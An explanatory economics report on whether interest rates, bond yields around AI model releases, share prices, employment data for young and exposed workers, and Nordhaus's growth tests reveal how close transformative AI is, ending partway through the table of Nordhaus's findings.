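Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year, even if they are sure to be alive and no richer then. The risk of death is the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. Growth is the growth in what people consume. The aversion parameter measures how strongly people dislike consuming much more in some years than in others. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which sets this parameter at 1, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

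Suppose impatience is 1%, utility is logarithmic and nobody expects extinction. If growth over the next year is certain to be 2%, the one-year rate is 3%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that growth will be 30% instead. The rate r then depends on the average value of a dollar next year:

1 ÷ (1 + r) = (0.8 ÷ 1.02 + 0.2 ÷ 1.30) ÷ 1.01 ≈ 0.929

This gives a rate of 7.7%. Putting the average growth rate of 7.6% into the simple formula would give 8.6%, which is too high, because an extra dollar matters most if growth is slow. If the 20% chance were of extinction instead of a boom, the term 0.2 ÷ 1.30 would disappear, because no one would be alive to spend the bond's payout. The rate would then be about 29%.

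Few people expect either outcome within a year, so longer-term rates are more useful. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with human-level AI arriving in the next 20 years, but a one-year rate depends only on what investors expect for the next year. Using the same assumptions as before, a ten-year rate would look like this:

| Chance of the event | Growth jumps from 2% to 30% after five years | Extinction within ten years |
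|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 10.4% |

If investors confidently expected either event, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. If they saw a 10% chance of it, rates would rise by only about one percentage point, which many ordinary events can also cause.

In the January 2023 essay that became their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made a similar calculation for 30-year rates. They used Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, which gave about a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and assumed a 15% chance that such AI would wipe out humanity. With these assumptions, their model gave a rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% without transformative AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points. The actual rate was 1.6%, so they concluded that either such AI was unlikely to come soon or investors were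 making an enormous mistake. Rates can't show whether investors expect a good or a bad outcome. Raising the assumed chance that transformative AI would wipe out humanity from 0% to 100% increased the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

### How well the theory fits past data

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using professional forecasts from 89 countries. They compared changes in expected growth over the next ten years with changes in ten-year real rates. Where they could, they took these rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. On average, when forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, the real rate was about half a point higher. The relationship was positive in every version of the test.

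But changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in rate changes. The main tests also left out cases where growth forecasts had moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though the results mostly held with those cases included. The evidence therefore comes from small changes in ordinary economies, and nobody knows whether the relationship would hold for a jump to 30% growth. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, high real rates have also tended to come before faster growth. But Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the periods they compared overlap and that the four economies tend to grow together.

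There is even less evidence on extinction. One study found that people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Another found that people who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both show that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, which gives the theory some support, but the people studied expected the rest of the world to carry on.

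Rapid growth could also leave interest rates unchanged. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI produced more of what people already buy, they would soon have enough, and extra money would matter less to them. If it produced new things they badly wanted, such as treatments for ageing, they might still want to save to buy them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect. Rates might also stay the same if people care mainly about how much they have compared with others, since growth that lifted everyone equally wouldn't change their relative position. Neither exception applies if people expect AI to cause extinction.

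### What bond yields do when new models come out

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about AI should move the prices of US government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by looking at bond yields. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises. The first version covered 15 model releases, according to MIT Sloan. A July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

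Yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for about six weeks, both on ordinary Treasury bonds and on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), the US version of inflation-linked bonds. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. The Ramsey rule seems to predict that good news about AI would raise yields instead.

Many other things affect bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the result with those from 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number of dates in each year. They corrected for testing many kinds of bonds. Changes as extreme as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time in a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, and 13% of the time in a window twice as long. A second test, which kept the release dates but shifted the yields in time, gave 8% and 15% for the same two windows.

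The pattern was clearer when good news was separated from bad, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions. The expected date of general AI moved closer around 17 releases, and yields fell around those. It moved further away around the other 13, and yields did not change significantly. For the 17 good-news releases, the corrected chance of so extreme a result was 0.7% in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. Removing three dates could make the result statistically insignificant, but no choice of three reversed it.

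Taken at face value in a simple model, each release lowered expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that would come to a fall of 1.5 points in expected growth or 2.9 points in the chance of an extreme outcome. Investors would have had to give up most of the growth they normally expect because AI was improving quickly, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations:

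- AI's gains may go mainly to people who own shares, while the people who buy bonds expect to lose income and so save more.
- The gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive and put some of it in bonds.
- Faster growth may make the US government more likely to repay its debts comfortably.

The first explanation requires only a modest fear. In the one-year example, if the average bond buyer sees a 20% chance that AI will cut their consumption by 10%, instead of a 20% chance of a boom, the interest rate falls from 3% to about 0.3%. In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Chow and colleagues argued that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, so rates should still rise if those investors expect to become richer. That argument is less convincing if the investors who gain from AI keep their money in shares and leave bonds to everyone else.

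Kung, Lustig and Paron argue for the third explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises, but much of government spending doesn't. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. They put the resulting fall in yields at about 0.7 points in one place and 1 point in another, so the size is uncertain even within their model. If this were the main explanation, the price of insurance against a US default should fall around good AI news, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern.

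In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) finds that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Users probably get more of the gains from open models, so this fits the idea that bond buyers care about who benefits. It could also be a coincidence, given how few releases there have been.

The event study is decent evidence that some investors think AI matters for the whole economy. Its results also make yields much harder to use as a warning. Modestly good news about AI might lower yields, while a firm belief in explosive growth would raise them, so yields could fall for some time as a crunch approached and then rise steeply.

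### Where yields stand in late 2026

The yield on ten-year TIPS was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In July 2026, the Treasury sold new ten-year TIPS at a yield of 2.438%, the highest at such a sale since 2008, according to Eastmoney's *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高* (2026). The yield reached 2.95% in early December, Lange (2026) reports in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*.

AI is almost certainly not the only reason for the rise in the yield since 2022. If it were, the table above would imply about a 17% chance of explosive growth starting in five years. But an ageing population may be holding rates down, in which case AI's effect could be larger than the rise suggests. The current yield is almost exactly the 3% that the Ramsey rule gives with no AI boom, though this means little because the rule's estimate was well above the actual rate in 2022.

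Long-term interest rates can also rise because of inflation policy. In October, the housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the year's rise in ten-year Treasury yields. In all three, much of the rise came from investors expecting higher short-term rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). Expected inflation had barely changed. Central banks keep short-term rates high to control inflation, but they would also keep them high if AI made the economy grow faster. The models can't show which of these reasons investors have in mind.

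Heavy borrowing by governments and companies also pushes rates up. Official projections quoted by Kung and colleagues show US government debt rising from 100% of national output to 172% by 2055. AI companies are now large borrowers too. A Reuters columnist argued in 2026 that AI investment, hopes of higher productivity and an oil shock linked to Iran were lifting yields. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, one of the three economists behind the original argument, agreed that borrowing for data centres was probably already affecting rates. Companies would have to borrow this money even if the data centres proved useless, so a bubble could also raise real rates.

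Halperin said that yields are evidence only against something like 30% growth arriving soon, and that even 5% growth would be hard to detect from them. The 30-year real yield was 2.75% at the time, which he described as the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. In July, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates as only "mild evidence" of a transformation.

Yields also move for reasons that nobody can quickly identify. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). That rise is nearly three times the size of the average effect that Andrews and Farboodi found around model releases. They could detect the effect only by averaging over many releases, which doesn't help someone interpret a single week's move.

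### Why share prices are harder to read

Share prices are a worse guide than bond yields to whether transformative AI is near, though they get more attention. Shares would be worthless if AI killed everyone. If AI went well, a government might take over the company that built it or tax away most of the profits. The company might also be unlisted, so its success wouldn't appear in any share index.

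Even broadly shared growth might not raise share prices, because it also raises interest rates. The price of a share whose dividends grow steadily is roughly:

price = yearly dividend ÷ (interest rate − growth)

With logarithmic utility and no risk of death, the interest rate equals impatience plus growth. Faster growth raises the interest rate and dividend growth equally, so the effects on the share price cancel. If impatience is 1%, the price is 100 times the dividend however fast the economy grows. If the aversion parameter is 2, a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 5% would cut the price from about 33 times the dividend to 17 times. Real investors also demand extra return for risk, so these multiples are far from realistic, but they show why it is uncertain whether faster growth would raise or lower share prices.

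News of faster AI progress can lower the share price of an AI chip maker, as the market's reaction to DeepSeek showed. Shares in Nvidia, the leading AI chip maker, fell 17% on 27 January 2025, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors had realised that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could build a strong model with surprisingly little computing power, and they feared that companies would need fewer chips. The next day Nvidia's shares rose by about half the percentage they had fallen, and they reached new highs within months.

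The timing of the crash was also odd, because DeepSeek had published the computing figures for its V3 model a month earlier and released its reasoning model, R1, a week before. Thousands of professional investors had good reason to read those papers. Either they took a month to understand them, or they understood them sooner and waited to see what others would do.

The sell-off in late 2026 had less to do with AI's capabilities. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Share prices fell again on 4 December. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats'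 victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction.

In the same weeks, METR and OpenAI both published evidence that AI progress was speeding up. Anyone using AI share prices to measure AI progress would have concluded that it was slowing. The rise in real yields in November may also have contributed to the fall in share prices, since higher rates make distant profits worth less today.

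Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500, a broad index of large US companies, showed little systematic response to model releases. Share prices still help show how easily AI companies can raise money, and a long slump would eventually lead to fewer new chips.

### Whether investors know more than governments

Share prices have sometimes revealed secrets. Chow and colleagues describe how the economist Armen Alchian used them in the 1950s to work out that the United States was using lithium in its hydrogen bombs. After the government announced the tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other candidate metals barely moved. Alchian wrote a paper about it, but his employer, the research organisation RAND, suppressed it.

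Information could leak through the supply chain because someone had to mine the lithium. The same could happen with AI if a company suddenly ordered far more chips or memory. But if a company sped up its research by using better algorithms on chips it already had, its suppliers would have no unusual orders to notice.

Some information about models does seem to reach investors early. In the event study, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Outside testers had early access to some of these models, and information may have leaked. But the British and American governments' AI institutes also tested at least one of the models, OpenAI's o1, before its release, so investors didn't necessarily learn about it before those governments did. A government without such access would have more to learn from prices.

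The main reason to trust market prices is that anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. This reasoning applies less well to bets on transformative AI, because someone who expects extinction doesn't expect to be alive to collect the winnings, and someone who expects abundance won't have much use for them. Chow and colleagues reply that the bet pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before AI transforms anything. If long-term real yields rose by three percentage points, a fund of bonds with an average wait of 20 years for their payments would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would make a large profit. People who expect either outcome can also borrow now and spend the money, which makes sense even if prices never correct.

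In practice, people who expected rapid AI progress have had better investments available than betting against bonds. The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.15 percentage points between the end of 2022 and March 2026, enough to cut the price of such bonds by roughly 23%, but anyone betting against them also had to pay the interest. The S&P 500 rose about 90% between the end of 2022 and early December 2026, and many AI shares rose far more. Investors who were right about AI therefore had little reason to use their money to correct bond prices. Halperin notes that people in San Francisco are committing tens of billions of dollars and their own careers to the belief that another industrial revolution is close. Most of that money has gone into AI companies, so bond yields may reveal little about what the best-informed people think.

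Another possibility is that most investors have never seriously considered the scenario. The event study is only limited evidence against this, because it shows that investors react to AI news, not that they have thought through what 30% growth or extinction would mean. In February 2026, Citrini published an essay, written as if from June 2028, in which AI replaces office workers, spending collapses and the economy spirals downwards. Share prices fell as the essay spread, though nobody can be sure that it was the cause. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead markets look. But the essay was fictional and contained no inside information, so if it did move prices, many investors must have been thinking about the possibility for the first time.

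## Jobs, hiring and wages

US payroll records up to June 2026 show young people's position worsening in the jobs where AI is most useful, though economists still disagree about how much of this AI has caused. The records show nothing like the mass replacement of office workers described in Citrini's essay.

### From a capable model to a lost job

A model that can do part of a job doesn't change employment until employers adopt it, reorganise work around it and decide they need fewer people. Soto and colleagues distinguish the cost of running a model from the cost of fitting it into a company's systems, which is hard to observe. An accounting firm might pay very little for a model to check an invoice, but it first has to connect the model to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and change what its clerks do.

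AI adoption is broad but shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI. The share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of job tasks.

The easiest way for an employer to reduce staff is to stop replacing people who leave. This avoids severance pay, and the employer can start hiring again if the AI works less well than expected. But it is slow. If 2% of a company's staff leave each month, a complete hiring freeze shrinks the workforce by 11% in six months (1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 0.11), and halving recruitment shrinks it by about 6%. Layoffs make sense later, if the employer wants to cut jobs faster than people leave.

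Hiring could fall even before AI can do the work. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) point out that an employer who expects AI to do a junior's job soon has little reason to recruit and train a junior now. This would make hiring an unusually early signal, but an unreliable one, because employers may be wrong about what AI will be able to do.

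Entry-level hiring should change first because people without a job depend on hiring, while experienced workers can keep the jobs they have. Beginners also do more of the routine work that AI handles well, such as debugging code or reviewing legal documents.

Total unemployment should change last. The official rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one, so a graduate who takes a job in a café or goes back to university doesn't raise it. New entrants to jobs exposed to AI are also a small part of the workforce, and other employers may be hiring.

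### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client employers from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which is roughly how much of the work a language model could do or help with. They compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

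Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, there would be 110 of them for every 100 in 2022, but there are only 89:

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 19%

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

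The headline figures from successive versions of the study can't be read as a single trend because they were not all calculated the same way. Earlier versions reported a relative decline of 13% using data up to July 2025, and then 16% with data up to September. Both figures were adjusted for changes affecting each employer as a whole, but the 19% figure is not. Without the adjustment, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in 11 months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the adjusted estimates changed more than the unadjusted ones when they improved how they processed the data.

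The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left or lost these jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations.

Base pay barely diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and shares. Pay may be a poor signal of automation anyway. The people who remain in a job may earn more if AI takes over the easy parts and leaves them the harder work, but pay may fall if AI takes over the expert parts, because more people can then do what is left.

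Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Young people's employment fell only in the first group. This is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, because a general downturn in office work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

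### Junior staff and programmers

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared employers instead of occupations. They used LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, or 3.7% of the total, and they had about 16% of the jobs.

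Junior employment at the adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms over six quarters, starting in early 2023, while senior employment continued its earlier trend. The decline again came from slower hiring, and junior staff at adopting firms became less likely to leave. When Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned firms by the date of their first such advertisement, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was down 8% after eight quarters.

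The decline began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were acting on what they expected AI to do, though their data can't test this directly. If those firms expected too much too soon, the decline may be temporary.

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) examines programmers of all ages, using the monthly household survey from which the US unemployment rate is calculated. It defines coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of US workers. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1% a year afterwards.

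A slump in the technology industry could also have caused this, so Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would be if they had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. After ChatGPT's release, actual coder employment grew about three percentage points a year more slowly than this benchmark. Over three years, the gap comes to roughly 500,000 jobs. The number of unemployed programmers would be smaller, because most of these people would have found other work.

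The timing is less clear than the total. The gap widened significantly only in mid-2024, which would make sense if employers waited to see how good the models became. But a formal statistical test put the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test picked up the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI. When they made the definition of a coder somewhat narrower or broader, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

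### Little change in the national picture

The Budget Lab at Yale has repeatedly looked for AI's effects across the whole US labour market and found little. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes its first analysis, which covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers measured how quickly the mix of occupations was changing, using a dissimilarity index:

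dissimilarity = ½ × the sum of the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs

The index is the proportion of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. If one occupation falls from 10% of workers to 8% and another rises from 5% to 7%, the index is 2%. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change had begun before AI was widespread at work. The Yale Budget Lab's update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

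These results are compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs would remove at most 0.6% of all employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11). That would barely change the dissimilarity index, which counts occupations and ignores age. If older workers took the same jobs, the index wouldn't change at all. The Yale results are good evidence against mass displacement, but they can't rule out a problem for workers starting their careers.

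Studies of recent graduates seem to conflict more directly. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that recent graduates' unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026 or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

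*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, compares graduates by subject. For those with the most AI-exposed degrees, employment was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu's data would count these graduates as employed, so much of the harm could be missing from unemployment figures. The average for all graduates could also obscure worse outcomes in a few subjects.

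### What else could have caused it

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022. That year, technology companies found they had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in US tax law made software development more expensive. Remote work may also have made employers less willing to take on beginners, who learn a lot from sitting near colleagues.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth. The ranges follow from the study's standard errors:

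| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may underestimate how much higher rates hurt employers of office workers.

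Earlier over-hiring explains more of the slump in technology jobs than of the gap for young workers. Crane and Soto found that the industries employing the most coders had about as many workers in 2025 as their growth before the pandemic would predict, which suggests that employment there was returning to normal. But coders also became a smaller share of those industries' workers, which over-hiring would explain only if the industries had hired too many coders in particular. In the payroll data, excluding technology firms or computer jobs made little difference to the gap for young workers.

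The pandemic boom complicates the payroll study's starting point. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall could be the boom reversing, but that gain had disappeared by late 2022, and relative employment kept falling for more than three years afterward.

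The tax change is harder to assess. From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it immediately. Studies disagree about whether this reduced research spending. The change should have affected technology firms most, but Crane and Soto also found the slowdown among coders in other industries.

Education is the most serious rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, perhaps because the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work. But the adjustment could also remove part of AI's effect, since AI may be best at knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks. The two causes are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations. Among occupations with few graduates, the most AI-exposed ones also lost young workers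 while the least exposed grew, so education can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of exposure measure matters too. The payroll study's main measure came from asking GPT-4 to rate tasks, although GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The main alternative is based on what people use Claude for, so it reflects real use, but only of one company's product. Crane and Soto compared the most exposed fifth of jobs under each measure and found that only about half of the workers were in both groups. Nearly all coders were in both, so the disagreement affects studies of office work in general more than studies of programming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures and found with each one that young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had fallen, by 10% to 13%.

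ADP's customers also may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, where it was not statistically significant. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services and disagreed mostly about education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey account for some of the difference.

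AI is probably part of the cause. The other explanations don't easily account for a gap that is still widening, is largest for the youngest workers, and appears mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. But nobody has measured how much of the gap AI caused, and the national shortfall could be much smaller than 19%.

### The labour market at the end of 2026

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). A fall that small is well within the survey's margin of error. We would expect low unemployment and stalled hiring if employers were keeping their staff but recruiting few people.

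White-collar employment looks weaker than total employment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that it has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They estimate that there are 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would be if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. They acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the pre-pandemic trend would otherwise have lasted until 2026.

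Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. These figures show how the AI boom can support total employment even while AI replaces some workers. Subtracting the layoffs from the construction jobs would be misleading, though, because many of the people who lost jobs have since found new ones, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

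Call centres may be the clearest case of a whole occupation shrinking. Their global employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). The decline began in rich countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. Moving jobs between countries wouldn't reduce the world total, though it could explain some of the losses in rich countries. The Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, The Straits Times reported. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

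### Why companies' explanations are weak evidence

A company cutting jobs has reasons to mention AI whether or not AI is doing the work. Investors may prefer to hear that the company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres could also truthfully say that AI was the reason, even if no model could do the jobs it had cut.

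Other companies have reason not to blame AI for layoffs, since doing so may upset staff and customers. Counts of announced layoffs also miss the jobs that employers never fill, and most of the effect seems to be in slower hiring.

Employers' predictions have been unreliable too. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey in which 78% of 804 US hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. But in the payroll data, young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. Layoffs may have started in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed graduates in California. That evidence comes from unemployment benefit claims, which don't depend on what employers say in public.

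### Ordinary automation or a general substitute

Automation doesn't always reduce employment in the occupation it affects. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers did, but the number of US tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. When an occupation does shrink, its workers can usually move to work that machines can't do.

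A general substitute for labour would be different. It would be AI that could do almost any job, including newly invented ones, for less than a person would cost. Systems that could do this only for work at a computer would probably come first, and displaced office workers would then compete for manual jobs. These signs could help distinguish it from ordinary automation:

| | Ordinary automation | General substitute for office work |
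|---|---|---|
| Who loses work | mostly beginners in some occupations | experienced workers too, across most occupations |
| Jobs where people work alongside AI | stable or growing | shrinking as AI works alone |
| Where displaced workers go | other office jobs, including new kinds | manual work or unemployment |
| Pay of experienced office workers | rises in some jobs and falls in others | falls widely |
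| What a growing company buys | AI and more staff | AI instead of more staff |

The evidence up to mid-2026 mostly fits the middle column. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10% between late 2022 and June 2026. Employment of coders was still rising, and many former call-centre workers were finding other office jobs. The last row may be the most revealing, because a recession also reduces hiring and pay, but companies don't normally expand without hiring during a recession.

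A general substitute could look like ordinary automation at first, since employers would still start by hiring fewer beginners. The difference would become visible only once losses spread to experienced workers and displaced workers had trouble finding other office jobs. The first version of the payroll study appeared 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and Crane and Soto's appeared after 40. A much larger effect would be easier to detect, and companies might need to reorganise less for AI that could use their existing software like a new employee. Mass layoffs would show up quickly in weekly claims for unemployment benefit. But if employers only stopped hiring, even a complete freeze would take months to shrink the workforce noticeably, and economists would then need more time to rule out an ordinary downturn.

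Employment data are even less likely to reveal the automation of AI research. Crane and Soto estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed fewer than 15,000 people, many of them not programmers. If all these employees worked in the United States and AI replaced them all, total US employment would fall by about 0.01%.

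## Tests for accelerating growth and productivity

If AI became a general substitute for labour, the whole economy should start to grow faster. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017; final journal version 2021) proposes six tests of whether this is happening. It defines a singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate in rich countries.

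### How cheaper machines could speed up growth

Computers have been getting cheaper for decades without making the economy grow faster. Nordhaus argues that this is because production also needs workers, energy and materials, so the effect of cheaper computers on growth depends on how easily computers and software (information capital) can replace those other inputs.

The elasticity of substitution between computing and labour measures how much firms shift from one to the other when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is 1.25 and computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.25% more computing per worker. Use rises by more than the price falls, so computing takes a growing share of what firms spend. If the elasticity is below 1, use rises by less than the price falls, and computing's share shrinks however good computers become.

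Nordhaus's simplest model has only two inputs, labour and information capital:

output growth = capital's share × growth in effective capital + labour's share × growth in labour

Effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by how productive it is. Suppose it grows 17% a year and the number of workers stays the same. Output then grows by nearly 6% a year if capital's share of income is a third, and by nearly 14% if the share is 80%. The elasticity determines which way the share moves:

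- Below 1, capital's share falls towards zero, and growth falls back to the pace of the scarce input, labour.
- At exactly 1, the share stays the same and growth is steady.
- Above 1, the share rises towards 100% and growth keeps accelerating.

Growth keeps accelerating in the last case because machines eventually make nearly everything, including more machines. If technology improves at a steady 10% a year, each machine produces 10% more every year. The economy turns a fixed fraction of that output into new machines, so the stock of machines grows by a larger percentage each year.

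Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that became 10% more productive each year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of the chart. Workers' share of income fell towards zero, but their wages were rising 200% a year by year 80 because output grew faster than their share fell. Rising wages therefore wouldn't rule out that a transition was under way.

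The 70 years depend heavily on the assumptions. In this kind of model, with σ as the elasticity,

capital's share ÷ labour's share = constant × (effective capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

For capital's share to rise from a third to 80%, the left-hand side has to increase eightfold, from 0.5 to 4. With an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so effective capital per worker has to grow by a factor of 8^5, or about 33,000. With an elasticity of 2, it has to grow only 64-fold. The time this takes varies enormously:

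| Growth in effective capital per worker | Elasticity of 1.25 | Elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 17% a year | 66 years | 26 years |
| Doubling every year | 15 years | 6 years |

The world's AI computing capacity has been growing even faster than the second row assumes, but it is still a small part of all capital.

### What the six tests found

Nordhaus applied the tests to US data up to about 2015. Several of them use total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and more capital don't explain.

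| Test | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Estimates for 1948–2014 run from 0.66 to 1.12 | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly between 1960 and 2012 | Negative |
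| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% to 1.6% between 1990 and 2012, but computers fell from 0.7% to 0.5% | Positive |
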